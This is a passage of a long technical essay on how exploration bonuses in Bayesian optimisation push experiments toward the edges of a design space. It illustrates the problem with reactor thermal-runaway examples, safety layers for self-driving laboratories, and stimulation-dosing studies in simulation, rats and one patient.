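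The bonus's weight mattered here, as it does in the reactor. At a weight of 1, 86% to 93% of the choices matched those of a greedy rule, and the four rules behaved alike. At 4, the bonus changed the choice in roughly half of the rounds. At 8, the default rule moved further into the corners and took 12 to 28 rounds to reach face and interior targets, when it reached them at all, compared with 3 to 8 for the reweighted rules.

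### The cost of starting with too few tests

A third set of experiments measured the pull by its cost. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* counts all the experiments needed to find the best setting, including the random ones at the start, and asks how the total depends on the number of random ones. The main test uses three settings with 11 levels each, 1,331 combinations in all. The function is a random draw from a Gaussian process, and the optimiser has the exact kernel that generated it. With expected improvement as the acquisition function, the average over 100,000 runs was as follows:

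- 1 random test at the start: about 94 experiments in total
- 16 random tests: about 76
- 35 random tests: about 81

Increasing the number of initial random tests from 1 to 16 reduces the total number of experiments by about 18, because scattered tests lower the uncertainty near the corners before the optimiser starts choosing. Beyond 16, more random tests increase the total. The searches that went from corner to corner after a single random test were run on this same grid. The model was correct, so a poor fit cannot explain why they went to the corners.

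The U-shape also appeared with four settings on the Ackley function, a standard test problem whose best point is at the centre. There the optimiser had to estimate the kernel from the data. Expected improvement, probability of improvement and UCB all showed the U-shape and needed the fewest experiments in total with about 3 initial tests. Spreading the initial tests evenly reduced the total by 1.4 to 2 experiments but did not change the best number of initial tests.

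The U-shape is more certain than its link to the corners. The paper does not prove the link and shows only a few trajectories, and in both problems the best setting was in the interior, so every early corner test was a detour. A further test supports the explanation, because when the acquisition function looked two experiments ahead, the lowest total fell to 73, with 11 initial tests, and the curve became flatter. A rule that looks only one step ahead ignores how little a corner test will help later choices. Siivola and colleagues also connect over-exploration of the boundary with looking only one step ahead.

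Running more random tests at the start makes the search more efficient, but it is not a safety measure, because 45% of the 1,331 combinations on the grid have at least one setting at its limit, even though only 8 are corners.

### Expected improvement has a weight that adjusts itself

Expected improvement has no exploration weight, yet it can produce the same drift. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the formula

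EI(x) = (μ(x) − y\*) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), where Z = (μ(x) − y\*) / σ(x)

Here y\* is the best result so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. A small increase in μ raises the score by Φ(Z) times that increase, and a small increase in σ raises it by φ(Z) times that increase. The ratio φ(Z)/Φ(Z) therefore acts as the exploration weight, and it is larger for settings that look less promising. It is 0.3 where the prediction is one standard deviation above the best result, 0.8 where the two are equal, and 2.4 where the prediction is two standard deviations below.

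In the reactor, the best yield so far is 0.9. Expected improvement is highest at about 78 °C, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.06 at 120 °C. It therefore stays inside the range, whereas UCB with a weight of 2 would leave it. Probability of improvement is even more cautious, at about 90% one degree above the best test and 14% at the upper limit. But if all three yields had been 0, expected improvement would equal 0.4σ(x) at every temperature and would choose a limit, just as UCB would. In general, if uncertainty is large compared with the differences in prediction, expected improvement ranks settings mainly by their standard deviation.

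In 2017, Kevin Swersky described how expected improvement keeps testing uncertain points along the boundary when there are many settings. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) disputes part of this account. It proves that expected improvement does not pick the point with the highest variance when the model is almost uninformed, meaning that the tested points are nearly uncorrelated.

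Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1, and consider a setting whose correlation is ρ with the best test so far and negligible with the other tests. Its predicted result is ρy\*, where y\* is the best test's result, and its variance is 1 − ρ². If y\* is above the prior mean and ρ is small, moving closer to the best test raises the prediction in proportion to ρ but lowers the variance only in proportion to ρ². A setting somewhat close to the best test therefore scores higher than one far from it, and the same holds for UCB at any fixed weight.

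This is consistent with the trips from corner to corner, because those searches began with one test. A single random test is about as likely to fall below the prior mean as above it, and a result below the mean lowers the predictions for nearby conditions. With several initial tests, at least one result is likely to be above the mean, which raises the predictions near it and favours staying close.

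### Thompson sampling in few and many dimensions

In the reactor, about 15% of curves drawn from the posterior are higher at 120 °C than at 80 °C, so Thompson sampling would choose the upper limit at most that often in the next round. UCB with a weight of 2 would choose it with certainty.

In the experiments in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, the performance of Thompson sampling hardly depended on the number of initial tests. The paper interprets this as a sign that the method avoids the corners, but it does not report how many of Thompson sampling's tests were near the boundary. Thompson sampling also searched more slowly. On the grid with three settings, it had higher regret than expected improvement, UCB and probability of improvement for every number of initial tests, though the paper warns that this may partly reflect chance in the chosen problems.

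Thompson sampling may not avoid the drift toward extreme conditions when an experiment has many settings. In *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared how widely different methods search on nine problems with between 2 and 180 settings. They measured this by the length of the shortest round trip through all the tested points. Thompson sampling explored about as much as expected improvement when there were few settings, but on the high-dimensional problems its tests were at first more spread out than those of random search. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute this to its choosing regions with high variance, far from earlier tests. They did not measure distance to the boundary, but when each setting has a fixed range, it is hard to spread tests more widely than random search does without moving toward the limits.

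In their results, UCB with a weight of 1 was among the best performers on both the synthetic and the realistic problems. Thompson sampling was among the best on the synthetic problems and the worst on the realistic ones. In Bånkestad and Sjölund's landscape, the boundary preference hardly mattered at a weight of 1. The problems differ, so 1 is not a safe value in general, but a laboratory may be able to weaken the drift by lowering the weight without giving up much performance.

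### How long the drift lasts

In the one-step experiment, the excess of boundary choices had disappeared by the time there were 25 initial tests. Bånkestad and Sjölund saw a similar decline within single runs on the Levy function, a standard test problem, with four settings and a weight of 2. Under the default rule, 67% of the first 12 choices fell in a wide zone near the boundary, compared with 32% of the last 21. Under the reweighted rules, the share rose from 27% to between 41% and 49%. These rules had left the uncertainty near the boundary unresolved, and the optimiser returned to it later. The delay is useful if the boundary is merely a poor place to look, but if it is dangerous, the laboratory still faces the dangerous tests later in the run.

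Noise slows the decline. If the prior variance is 1, the noise has standard deviation s and no other tests are nearby, n tests at one setting leave

σ = s / √(n + s²)

With s = 0.1, a single test lowers σ to 0.10, which leaves little bonus for returning to the same setting. With s = 1, σ is still 0.71 after one test and 0.50 after three. At a weight of 2, the bonus after three tests is then 1.0, as large as the difference in predicted yield that kept the reactor's optimiser inside the range at lower weights. Noise also shrinks that difference, because the model moves its predictions towards the prior mean when single results are unreliable. With s = 1, one isolated test shifts the prediction at the tested setting only halfway to the measured result. An optimiser can therefore stay at the limits for longer in problems where responses vary widely, such as choosing the strength of a nerve stimulus.

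More settings also prolong the drift because they create more edges to test. *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (2018) points out that many of these tests are at places where nobody expects the best result. According to *BOCK* (2018), data points in high dimensions also tend to lie far apart, so they do little to reduce the uncertainty near the boundary. In the controlled landscape, the default rule reached an interior target in 68% of runs with two settings, 19% with three and 42% with four. The budget after the initial design also rose, from 19 to 32 to 45 rounds, so these rates do not isolate the effect of dimension, but the larger budgets did not restore the success rate seen with two settings.

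Bånkestad and colleagues doubt that failing to find the exact maximum of the score weakens the pull towards extreme conditions, because any method that climbs the score will move towards the region where the uncertainty is high. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) reports that over-exploration is a particular problem when the software searches the whole continuous range for the maximum, since the maximum is often on the boundary. Its method instead scores a finite set of candidates, each made by changing a few settings of a good earlier result. For expected improvement, *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* finds that more and more places have equal scores as the number of settings grows, which leaves a climbing method with almost no slope to follow. Two programs with the same model and acquisition function may therefore propose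 different experiments, so a laboratory can learn how strongly its own system favours the edges only by recording where the proposals fall.

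## When the edge of the design space is hazardous and when it is not

A proposal to run an experiment at the edge of the design space is dangerous only if the limits extend into hazardous settings, the hazard rises towards an edge, and the objective does not include the hazard. All three conditions depend on the chemistry and on the people who set up the search.

Extreme conditions need not be hazardous. In *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) grew thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide, at temperatures between 700 and 900 °C. The failures they report were films without the intended crystal structure, so a bad choice of conditions wasted a growth run.

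The objective can also reflect part of the hazard by accident. If overheating destroys the product, the yield falls, and after one bad result the model predicts poor yields under similar conditions. But the uncertainty bonus can still cause that first bad test, and the yield may be excellent even as the pressure in the vessel approaches its limit.

### How heat and concentration combine

Suppose the reactor has two more settings, the concentrations c₁ and c₂ of two reactants, each between half and twice its usual value. For a second-order reaction, in which one molecule of each reactant takes part, the rate is proportional to

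exp(−E / RT) · c₁ · c₂

Here E is the activation energy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. With an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol, going from 80 to 120 °C speeds the reaction up about 16-fold. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a rule of thumb that the rate doubles with every 10 °C, which also works out to a 16-fold increase over 40 °C. Doubling both concentrations multiplies the rate by another 4, for a total increase of about 64-fold.

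The table shows the rate relative to the rate at 80 °C and the usual concentrations. The columns for 20 and 120 °C cover the eight corners of the box, since either reactant can be the one doubled.

| Concentrations | 20 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halved | 0.001 | 0.25 | 4 |
| One halved, one doubled | 0.004 | 1 | 16 |
| Both doubled | 0.015 | 4 | 64 |

If the tests so far lie symmetrically in the box, σ is the same at all eight corners. The bonus is then the same for a cold, dilute mixture in which almost nothing happens as for a hot, concentrated one that releases heat 64 times as fast as usual. The predictions do differ between corners, but they can make a hazardous choice more likely. A slow reaction gives a poor yield in a fixed time, so after a few cold tests the predictions favour the hot corners, just as the poor yield at 45 °C led the reactor's optimiser to rank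 120 °C above 20 °C.

### From surplus heat to a burst vessel

HSE explains that thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings remove it. The excess heat warms the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which collects lessons from chemical accidents, adds that heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly.

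Suppose the coolant is at 20 °C, and at 80 °C it can remove 20 times the heat that the usual mixture produces. Counting that heat as 1 unit, the reactor copes with either change alone but not with both:

- At 80 °C with both concentrations doubled, the reaction produces 4 units and the coolant can remove 20.
- At 120 °C with the usual concentrations, the reaction produces 16 units and the coolant can remove 33.
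- At 120 °C with both concentrations doubled, the reaction produces 64 units and the coolant can still remove only 33.

The pressure that develops during a runaway may be more dangerous than the temperature itself. According to HSE, it can cause catastrophic failure of the vessel. The European Commission says this can happen after a cooling failure. The unreacted material keeps reacting and heats the mixture in proportion to the amount left, and the higher temperature may start a decomposition reaction that releases more heat. Doubling both concentrations doubles the amount of reactant per litre, so without cooling the mixture would warm by about twice as many degrees.

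One accident in the bulletin shows how small an excess can cause a runaway reaction. A plant making synthetic resin loaded a vessel with a mixture of about 75% dicyclopentadiene instead of the required 50%. The reaction ran away and burst the vessel, killing three people and injuring eleven. The vessel's safety valve was too small. An operator had apparently filled the vessel wrongly, so the case is evidence about the chemistry, not about how algorithms choose experiments.

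The hazard also depends on the size of the vessel. A vessel ten times as wide, with the same shape, holds a thousand times the volume but has only a hundred times the surface, so each litre gets a tenth of the cooling. A corner of the design space that is harmless in a droplet may therefore be dangerous in a ten-litre vessel. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) reviews applications from miniaturised reactors to larger-scale processes. A laboratory that keeps the same search box when it scales up has to check the limits again.

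### Hazards that are not at the edge, and edges that are not hazardous

Half of the corners in the reactor example are cold, and at 20 °C the reaction runs about 260 times more slowly than at 80 °C. A test at a cold corner is safe, but the chemist learns almost nothing from it. The same is true of a drug at zero dose or a stimulator at zero current, so the only harm the bonus does at these edges is to waste experiments.

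The lower limit can also be the hazardous one. The European Commission's list of standard events that can set off an accident includes high temperature and high reactant concentration, but also low temperature, low catalyst concentration and low or no flow. If a chemist gradually adds a reactant to a vessel that is too cold, the reactant can accumulate and then react all at once when the mixture warms up. Plants usually store acrylic acid with inhibitors under an atmosphere containing at least 5% oxygen, because it may otherwise polymerise and heat up. If an optimiser could vary the oxygen content, zero would be the hazardous end. Which end counts as low can also depend on how somebody wrote the recipe, because a lower limit on solvent is the same physical condition as an upper limit on reactants.

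Some hazards lie in the interior of the design space. Methane burns in air at concentrations between about 5% and 15%. If the design space runs from 0 to 20%, the flammable mixtures fill the middle half of the range, and neither end is flammable. After one test at each end, uncertainty is highest at 10% methane, close to the 9.5% at which there is just enough oxygen to burn all the fuel. A remedy that moves tests from the edges to the interior would make this search more dangerous.

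Categorical settings, such as the choice of solvent, often have no edge. Desimpel and colleagues describe the common method of one-hot encoding, which gives each solvent its own column, with a 1 for the chosen solvent and a 0 for the others. All solvents are then equally far apart, and none is more extreme than another. The bonus is still larger for solvents with few tests, some of which may be incompatible with the other ingredients. For example, sodium hydride, a common base, can react violently with the solvent dimethylformamide. Chemists can instead describe each solvent by numbers calculated from its molecular structure. The distances between solvents then vary, and outlying solvents get a larger bonus.

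Sometimes the best setting is at the edge, and the exploration bonus can then help the optimiser find it. If that edge is dangerous, only a constraint would keep the optimiser out. Lowering the exploration weight is not enough, because the optimiser will follow its predictions to the edge once it has a few good results nearby.

### If a competent laboratory sets the limits

The main objection to the argument is that a competent laboratory would never include dangerous settings in the design space. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend this for known hazards, such as unsafe temperatures: remove the settings before the software looks for the highest score. This can work very well. If the chemist in the original one-setting reactor lowers the maximum from 120 to 110 °C, the new limit scores only 1.27 at an exploration weight of 2. The best interior temperature, about 81 °C, scores 1.45, so the next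 test is there. Lowering the maximum excludes the hottest settings and also reduces the score at the edge, because the new limit is closer to the existing tests.

The objection is weaker when there are several settings, because people usually set limits one variable at a time, while the hazard depends on the combination. In the cooling example, 120 °C and doubled concentrations are each acceptable on their own. To exclude the combination, the chemist would have to lower the maximum temperature to about 107 °C for every mixture, or the maximum concentration to about 1.4 times the usual value at every temperature. Even then, the cooling would have almost no spare capacity.

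A joint limit loses less of the design space. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, defines the permitted region by a list of functions that must all be zero or below at the same time:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

Here x is the whole state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures and materials. One of the functions could be the heat produced minus the heat the coolant can remove, which would exclude the dangerous corner but still allow hot, dilute mixtures. But someone has to know that function, or the system has to learn it from measurements, as safe exploration methods try to do.

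Laboratories also have a good reason to choose wide limits. Wakabayashi and colleagues argue that when researchers narrow the range by experience or intuition, the best setting may fall outside it. Their earlier study had varied one growth condition at a time, within the range where the intended crystal structure was known to form. In 2022 they searched three conditions together over wider ranges. In 35 runs they reached a residual resistivity ratio (a measure of a metal film's purity) of 80.1, the highest value yet reported for films of this material under tensile strain. The best setting was well inside the limits on all three conditions, not at the edge of the wider range.

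A chemist may set 120 °C as a ceiling that nobody expects to reach, but an optimiser with a high exploration weight may choose it for the next experiment. Any overshoot by the heater then takes the mixture past the limit. Limits for an optimiser therefore need a larger safety margin than limits for a person who would stay away from them anyway.

The people who set the limits may not be chemists. *Chemist Eye* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for self-driving laboratories, notes that these laboratories often involve researchers from engineering or computer science, who may not have the same background in chemical safety as chemists. The objection is strongest for a familiar reaction with few settings, run by people who know its hazards. But optimisers are most useful for unfamiliar reactions with many settings.

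### Finding limits by calorimetry

Process chemists use tests as well as judgement to find safe limits. HSE recommends starting with the literature and theoretical calculations, but warns that these do not replace testing. Differential scanning calorimetry heats a few milligrams of material and shows the temperature at which it decomposes. Adiabatic calorimeters, which let almost no heat escape, then measure how fast a runaway reaction would produce heat and gas. Engineers use the results to work out whether the vessel would fail and how large a vent it needs.

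One result of these tests is the time to maximum rate, which is how long a runaway takes to reach its peak if all cooling stops. A workshop document from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, gives the formula

TMR = c R T₀² / (q₀ E)

where c is the heat capacity per gram, T₀ is the starting temperature in kelvins and q₀ is the rate of heat release per gram at the start. It ignores the reactant that gets used up on the way. If the time is 24 hours for the usual mixture at 80 °C, it is about 1.9 hours at 120 °C, and about 28 minutes at 120 °C with both concentrations doubled. The seminar also warns of a point of no return, after which the reactor can no longer be cooled even if the cooling system recovers. At the corner, an unattended laboratory would have less than half an hour to react.

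Calorimetry results apply only to the mixture tested, but the optimiser in a self-driving laboratory varies solvent, catalyst and concentration, so it will propose mixtures that nobody has tested. Chemists can test the worst foreseeable combination and set the limits from that result, which is safe if they have identified the worst combination correctly.

### Interlocks, checks and human review

An interlock is a device that blocks or stops an operation when a measured value crosses a limit. HSE lists such trips among the protective measures for reactors, along with pressure relief, emergency cooling and quench systems that stop the reaction. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) says interlocks and enclosures reduce people's exposure in automated laboratories but cannot eliminate the risk, because people still have to set up the systems and intervene.

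Recent designs add checks before the run. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), a simulated copy of the laboratory rejects any plan that exceeds a container's volume or the maximum stirring speed, or that combines reagents which could react dangerously. The reagent check addresses the solvent problem, which limits on numerical settings cannot address. After each run, people review a reconstruction that shows video alongside the code, but this review can only help correct later runs.

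Checking the recipe is not enough if the equipment is in the wrong state. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) argues that many safety risks arise when a run goes ahead without a check of the devices' live state, for example when a robot hands over a plate that is still hot. *PREVENT* (2025) finds that laboratory robots still have relatively few ways to determine whether it is safe to proceed, and that common sensors miss small hazards such as a spill or a dropped vial.

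*Safe-SDL* combines several safety layers in case any one fails. It builds them into the system because an automated laboratory may have no trained chemist in the room to recognise the signs of a runaway and act. Each operation must pass a simulation and a safety test before the hardware starts. A controller then monitors the run and replaces any dangerous command with the closest safe one. The paper's benchmark results show that language models made significant safety errors, but not how often these layers would stop a hazardous proposal from a Bayesian optimiser.

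When a controller overrides the setting that the optimiser requested, the laboratory has to record the setting that the reactor actually reached. If the optimiser requests 120 °C, the controller holds the reactor at 108 °C, and the software records the yield under 120 °C, the model's uncertainty at 120 °C falls even though nobody has tested that temperature.

### After a refused or failed run

Suppose the reactor's optimiser, at a weight of 2, proposes 120 °C and an interlock blocks it. If the software records nothing, the data and the scores stay the same, so the optimiser will propose 120 °C again. Wakabayashi and Otsuka likewise warn that if a laboratory discards failed syntheses, the optimiser may keep proposing similar conditions.

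Removing the refused temperature from the list helps only a little. If the optimiser may choose any whole degree, it will next propose 119 °C, then 118 °C, and so on down to 114 °C, because each scores higher than anything in the interior. It turns to 81 °C only after seven refusals. Giving the optimiser the interlock's threshold is better, because it can then exclude all higher temperatures at once.

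When nobody knows the threshold, the laboratory can record the failure as a poor result. Wakabayashi and colleagues propose floor padding, which assigns a failed run the worst value seen so far. In the reactor, the worst yield is −0.8, and recording it at 120 °C lowers both the prediction and the uncertainty there. With a weight of 2, the next choice is close to 80 °C, where the score is 1.49, compared with 1.12 at the cold limit.

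Wakabayashi and colleagues tested the method on two artificial functions with built-in regions of failure. They ran each search five times for 100 observations and compared floor padding with fixed penalties of 0 and −1. Early in the search, the better fixed penalty was 0 on one function and −1 on the other. Floor padding started quickly on both without tuning, but on one function it finished behind the fixed penalty of −1. Adding a classifier to predict which settings would fail tended to slow the search. In the growth experiment, one of the five initial films failed, and they recorded it with the worst measured ratio, 13.1. The best initial film had a ratio of 33.4, and the search raised this to 80.1.

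Floor padding is a limited safety measure. It responds to a failure only after it has happened. By then, no harm has been done if an interlock refused the run, but a great deal has if the vessel burst. A run that nearly burst the vessel but gave a good yield doesn't count as a failure. The value recorded for a failure is also invented, and it affects nearby predictions. In the reactor, padding at 120 °C lowers the predicted yield at 110 °C from 0.06 to −0.44, although neither temperature has been tested. If 110 °C is safe and productive, the padding will delay that discovery.

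How to treat a failed run also depends on why it failed. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise more care when a result is missing because of a fault in the measurement or equipment, since the failure then gives no information about the material. The same applies when an interlock blocks a run because the previous vessel is still hot. The right response is to wait and repeat the run, because assigning it a poor value would wrongly mark the setting as bad.

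### Screening out futile experiments

Another kind of check rejects experiments that could not beat the best result so far even with a yield of 100%. Senthil Vel, Spils and colleagues (2025) use it in *Adaptive boundary constraint in Bayesian optimization*, where the optimiser has to replace each futile experiment with another. In a real reaction with several kinds of settings, 50% of the experiments chosen by standard Bayesian optimisation were futile. With the check, the optimiser avoided them and found a better result in fewer experiments.

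That figure measures waste, and the constraint was not designed to detect danger. For some objectives, it could remove the safer part of the design space. Suppose a chemist measures throughput as concentration times yield divided by reaction time, and the best result so far is a 60% yield at 1 mol/L in 10 minutes, or 0.06 mol/L per minute. A mixture at 0.5 mol/L for 10 minutes can reach at most 0.05, so the constraint rejects it. The remaining conditions have higher concentrations or shorter reaction times, and a short reaction often needs a higher temperature to give a good yield. A laboratory that uses such a screen still needs separate limits on hazard.

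### Accidents on record

A single web search found no documented accident caused by an optimiser's choice of settings. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the search did not cover news archives or accident databases, and laboratories have reasons not to publicise fires and near misses. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, refers to "potential accidents" that range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

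The European Commission's review of 90 runaway-reaction accidents cannot fill the gap because it dates from 2016, before self-driving laboratories were common. Recurring causes of those accidents include wrong recipes, adding reactants all at once and failing to start the stirrer. The hazards that *PREVENT* and *Chemist Eye* describe for automated laboratories are mostly spills, broken glass, collisions and battery fires, which can happen at any setting in the design space.

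## Evidence from stimulation dosing and laboratory hardware

In electrical brain stimulation, the upper end of the design space is a high dose, and slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The most direct evidence linking the exploration bonus to dose comes from a simulation study, *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025), in which the optimiser chose the amplitude (the strength of the current) and the pulse width (the length of each pulse). Experiments on animals, patients and chemical reactors are closer to practice, but they seldom report how many of the chosen settings lay at a limit.

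### Simulated patients with a limit on dose

The amplitude ran from 0 to 500 μA and the pulse width from 0 to 200 μs, ranges that suit rodents. A patient's tolerance depends largely on the charge in each pulse, which is proportional to amplitude times pulse width, so a strong pulse has to be short. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge approximated this limit with a curve across the high-dose part of the two-dimensional range, using a different curve for each simulated patient.

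For each of 240 patients, they made a smooth response surface by adding sine waves, then scaled it down to zero at zero amplitude, at zero pulse width and along the tolerability limit. The best setting improved the response by between 0.1 and 0.6. Each measurement had noise with a standard deviation of 1, so these improvements are also effect sizes (Cohen's d), meaning the improvement divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The range is realistic, since the average effect size within a single subject was 0.42 across 42 studies of stimulation and drugs, and about a third of the studies had one below 0.2.

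Each search began with six low-dose tests and ran for eight sessions of 150 trials. The model was a Gaussian process with a Matérn-5/2 kernel, and the software re-estimated its lengthscale and prior variance every 150 trials. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge compared five acquisition functions:

- Variance maximisation tests the most uncertain setting.
- UCB uses an exploration weight that grows with the number of trials.
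- GIBBON chooses the test that should reveal most about the best achievable result.
- ε-greedy tests the setting with the best prediction 10% of the time. Otherwise it picks at random from the settings that offer the best trade-offs between prediction and uncertainty.
- PF-GIBBON uses GIBBON 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same trade-offs.

Each search's score was the true benefit of the setting the model predicted to be best, divided by the largest benefit available. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the chosen setting works no better than leaving the stimulator off.

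### Where the simulated tests went

UCB and variance maximisation put the largest shares of their tests on the boundary, which here includes both the sides of the box and the tolerability limit. For every acquisition function except variance maximisation, this share was largest when the effect was weak. The exception is expected, because variance maximisation does not use the test results.

The study's UCB formula makes boundary settings easier to select when effects are weak. Its exploration weight starts at 3.4 and reaches 7.4 by trial 1,200. Since the response is zero on most of the boundary, the best response exceeds the response there by the effect size. With an effect size of 0.1 and a weight of 7.4, a boundary setting outscores the best one if its standard deviation is just 0.014 higher, even when the model predicts both responses correctly. With an effect size of 0.6, the difference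 has to be 0.08. Weak effects also take more tests to measure. The average of 100 tests at a single setting has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the weakest effect.

All five acquisition functions scored above 0.8 for effect sizes greater than 0.3. At an effect size of 0.2, the best of them, GIBBON, scored 0.7. At 0.1, the best score was 0.223, and UCB did no better than choosing settings at random, even after 1,200 trials.

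Dastin-van Rijn and Widge then looked for the cause in the model, without an optimiser. They spread between 2 and 1,024 tests evenly over the space and divided the total variance at points on the boundary by the total over the space. This ratio rose with the number of tests, generally rose with longer lengthscales, and was highest with three settings. They also counted how many extra boundary tests were needed to bring the ratio below 1, and that number grew steeply as they increased the number of evenly spread tests.

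The growing ratio is compatible with their finding that the share of tests on the boundary fell from session to session, because UCB responds to differences in standard deviation, not ratios of variance. Suppose the variance is 0.4 at the edge and 0.1 inside. The ratio is then 4, and the standard deviations differ by 0.32. If more tests reduce the variances to 0.01 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 10, but the standard deviations differ by only 0.07. The growing exploration weight offsets part of this decline. The optimiser's own boundary tests also reduce the uncertainty there, an effect that an evenly spread design does not show.

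Searches that ran more tests at the boundary tended to end with worse settings. Boundary sampling accounted for about 17% of the variation in transformed final performance scores (R² = 0.168). This is only weak evidence that boundary sampling caused the failures, because a small effect both leads to more tests at the boundary and makes the best setting harder to find. A regression that pools searches with small and large effects would show an association even if the boundary tests did no harm.

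### A kernel with zero variance at the boundary

A better test of the cause is to remove the uncertainty at the boundary and see whether the search improves. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge did this with an iterated Brownian bridge kernel. The simplest kernel of this family, for a setting that runs from 0 to 1, is

k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) − x x′

The prior variance is then x(1 − x), which is 0.25 in the middle and zero at both limits. The limits therefore get no exploration bonus, even though nobody has tested them. The prior also fixes the predicted response there, in this case at zero.

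The study uses a smoother version with a short lengthscale, about an eighth of the range. For amplitude, this makes the prior variance just over a quarter of its central value at 25 μA from a limit and about 86% of it at 63 μA. The low variance therefore steers the optimiser away from only a narrow strip near each limit. The kernel's lengthscale sets the width of that strip, regardless of how quickly side effects increase near the tolerability limit.

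The kernel affects only the sides of the box, but the tolerability limit runs through the inside. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge therefore added a warp, a change of coordinates that stretches the permitted region until its curved limit lies along the upper and right-hand sides of the box. Settings on the zero-dose sides stay where they are, and settings near the tolerability limit move the most. After the warp, the kernel's variance is also zero along the tolerability limit.

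Early in the search, the best score among the five acquisition functions improved from 0.073 to 0.647. At an effect size of 0.1, the best score rose from 0.223 to 0.702. By the eighth session, all five averaged above 0.8.

With the new kernel, UCB became the best performer overall, although PF-GIBBON did better on weak effects. UCB is just as optimistic with this kernel as with the standard one, so its improvement suggests that the problem was the variance estimate rather than optimism. But the study did not test the standard kernel with a low exploration weight, which might have fixed part of the problem, as it did in the simulations by Bånkestad and Sjölund.

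### How much the simulation says about danger

No simulated patient received a dose above the tolerability limit, because Dastin-van Rijn and Widge gave the optimiser the true limit as a constraint. It could still test settings on the limit. They note that such limits are sometimes known in advance, as with charge density, but that sensitivity varies between patients. If a clinic overestimated a patient's limit by 10%, every test on the supposed limit would be an overdose, while tests well inside it would still be tolerable. The study shows that the optimiser often chooses settings where such an error would matter, but it does not measure the harm.

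The study also does not separate safe boundary tests from potentially harmful ones, so the share of tests at the dangerous end is unknown. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge describe the boundary tests as mostly ineffective or actively harmful. A test at zero amplitude or zero pulse width is ineffective but safe, while a test at the tolerability limit may be harmful. Starting at low doses makes tests at the high end more likely early on, because the first six tests have already reduced the uncertainty near zero.

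The comparison between kernels also gives the new kernel two advantages. The simulated responses vanish on most of the boundary, and the new kernel assumes zero response there, so its model starts with correct information that the standard model has to learn from noisy tests. The new kernel also has fixed parameters, while the standard one needs its lengthscale and prior variance estimated from the data. With an effect size of 0.1, those estimates could be poor, especially early in the search. Some of the rise from 0.073 to 0.647 may therefore come from avoiding bad estimates rather than the boundary. Running the standard kernel with fixed parameters would have separated these effects.

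Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that their kernel cannot find a best setting that lies on the boundary. They suggest widening the limits so the best setting falls inside them. That works for a limit chosen for convenience, but widening a tolerability limit means allowing doses the patient cannot tolerate.

### Real-time optimisation in rats

The same laboratory soon tested a version of the method on live rats with an electrode in the striatum, a region deep in the brain (preprint: Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025, *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*). The rats performed a task in which the rule for earning food kept changing, and the optimiser searched for the stimulation amplitude that made them respond fastest. After every trial, it added the reaction time to the model and chose the next amplitude between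 0 and 350 μA. Each rat completed 775 such trials over five sessions. In five other sessions, the amplitudes came from an evenly spread sequence.

In all six rats, the optimiser settled on an amplitude above zero, close to the one found by spreading trials evenly, but in fewer trials. In a follow-up test, the individual settings shortened reaction times by at least 52 milliseconds, about as much as the laboratory's standard 300 μA did. The researchers had needed months of manual testing to find that standard amplitude.

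Several rats reacted fastest at amplitudes near the upper limit of 350 μA, so the response did not vanish at the boundary, unlike in the simulation. This is because the researchers set the limit only 17% above the standard amplitude, whereas the simulated range extended to doses the patient could not tolerate. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues had prepared for this by combining the Brownian bridge kernel with an S-shaped prior mean, so that the model could still find a best setting at a limit.

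The experiment did not compare the new kernel with a standard one, and the preprint does not report how often the optimiser chose a limit. The experiment therefore shows that the modified method works in animals, but not that the standard method would have drifted to high doses. In most rats, the amplitude that shortened reaction times the most also slightly reduced accuracy and lengthened the delay before the rat started a trial. The optimiser's score included only reaction time, so it omitted these side effects. They would remain even without an exploration bonus, because the optimiser would still favour the high dose for its measured benefit.

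### Stimulation in people

In the one detailed human case, doctors kept control of the dose. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization Successfully Treats Central Post-Stroke Pain* (Dastin-van Rijn, König and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 45-year-old woman whose facial pain had resisted many drugs. Her doctors first determined safe amplitudes by hand and found the current at which her muscles began to respond. The optimiser then proposed only frequency and pulse width. For each proposal, the staff varied the amplitude and the patient chose the level she preferred.

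The rule was a form of Thompson sampling, which penalised high-energy settings. The patient tried 21 settings at one electrode site and 17 at the other. Her pain rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 0, and the doctors saw no seizures or seizure-like activity. She had experienced twitching, numbness and difficulty speaking during a manual sweep of settings before the optimisation began. The report does not give the number of the optimiser's proposals that lay at a limit. Even with that number, the trial could not have shown an unrestrained drift to high doses, because a human controlled the amplitude and the rule penalised energy use.

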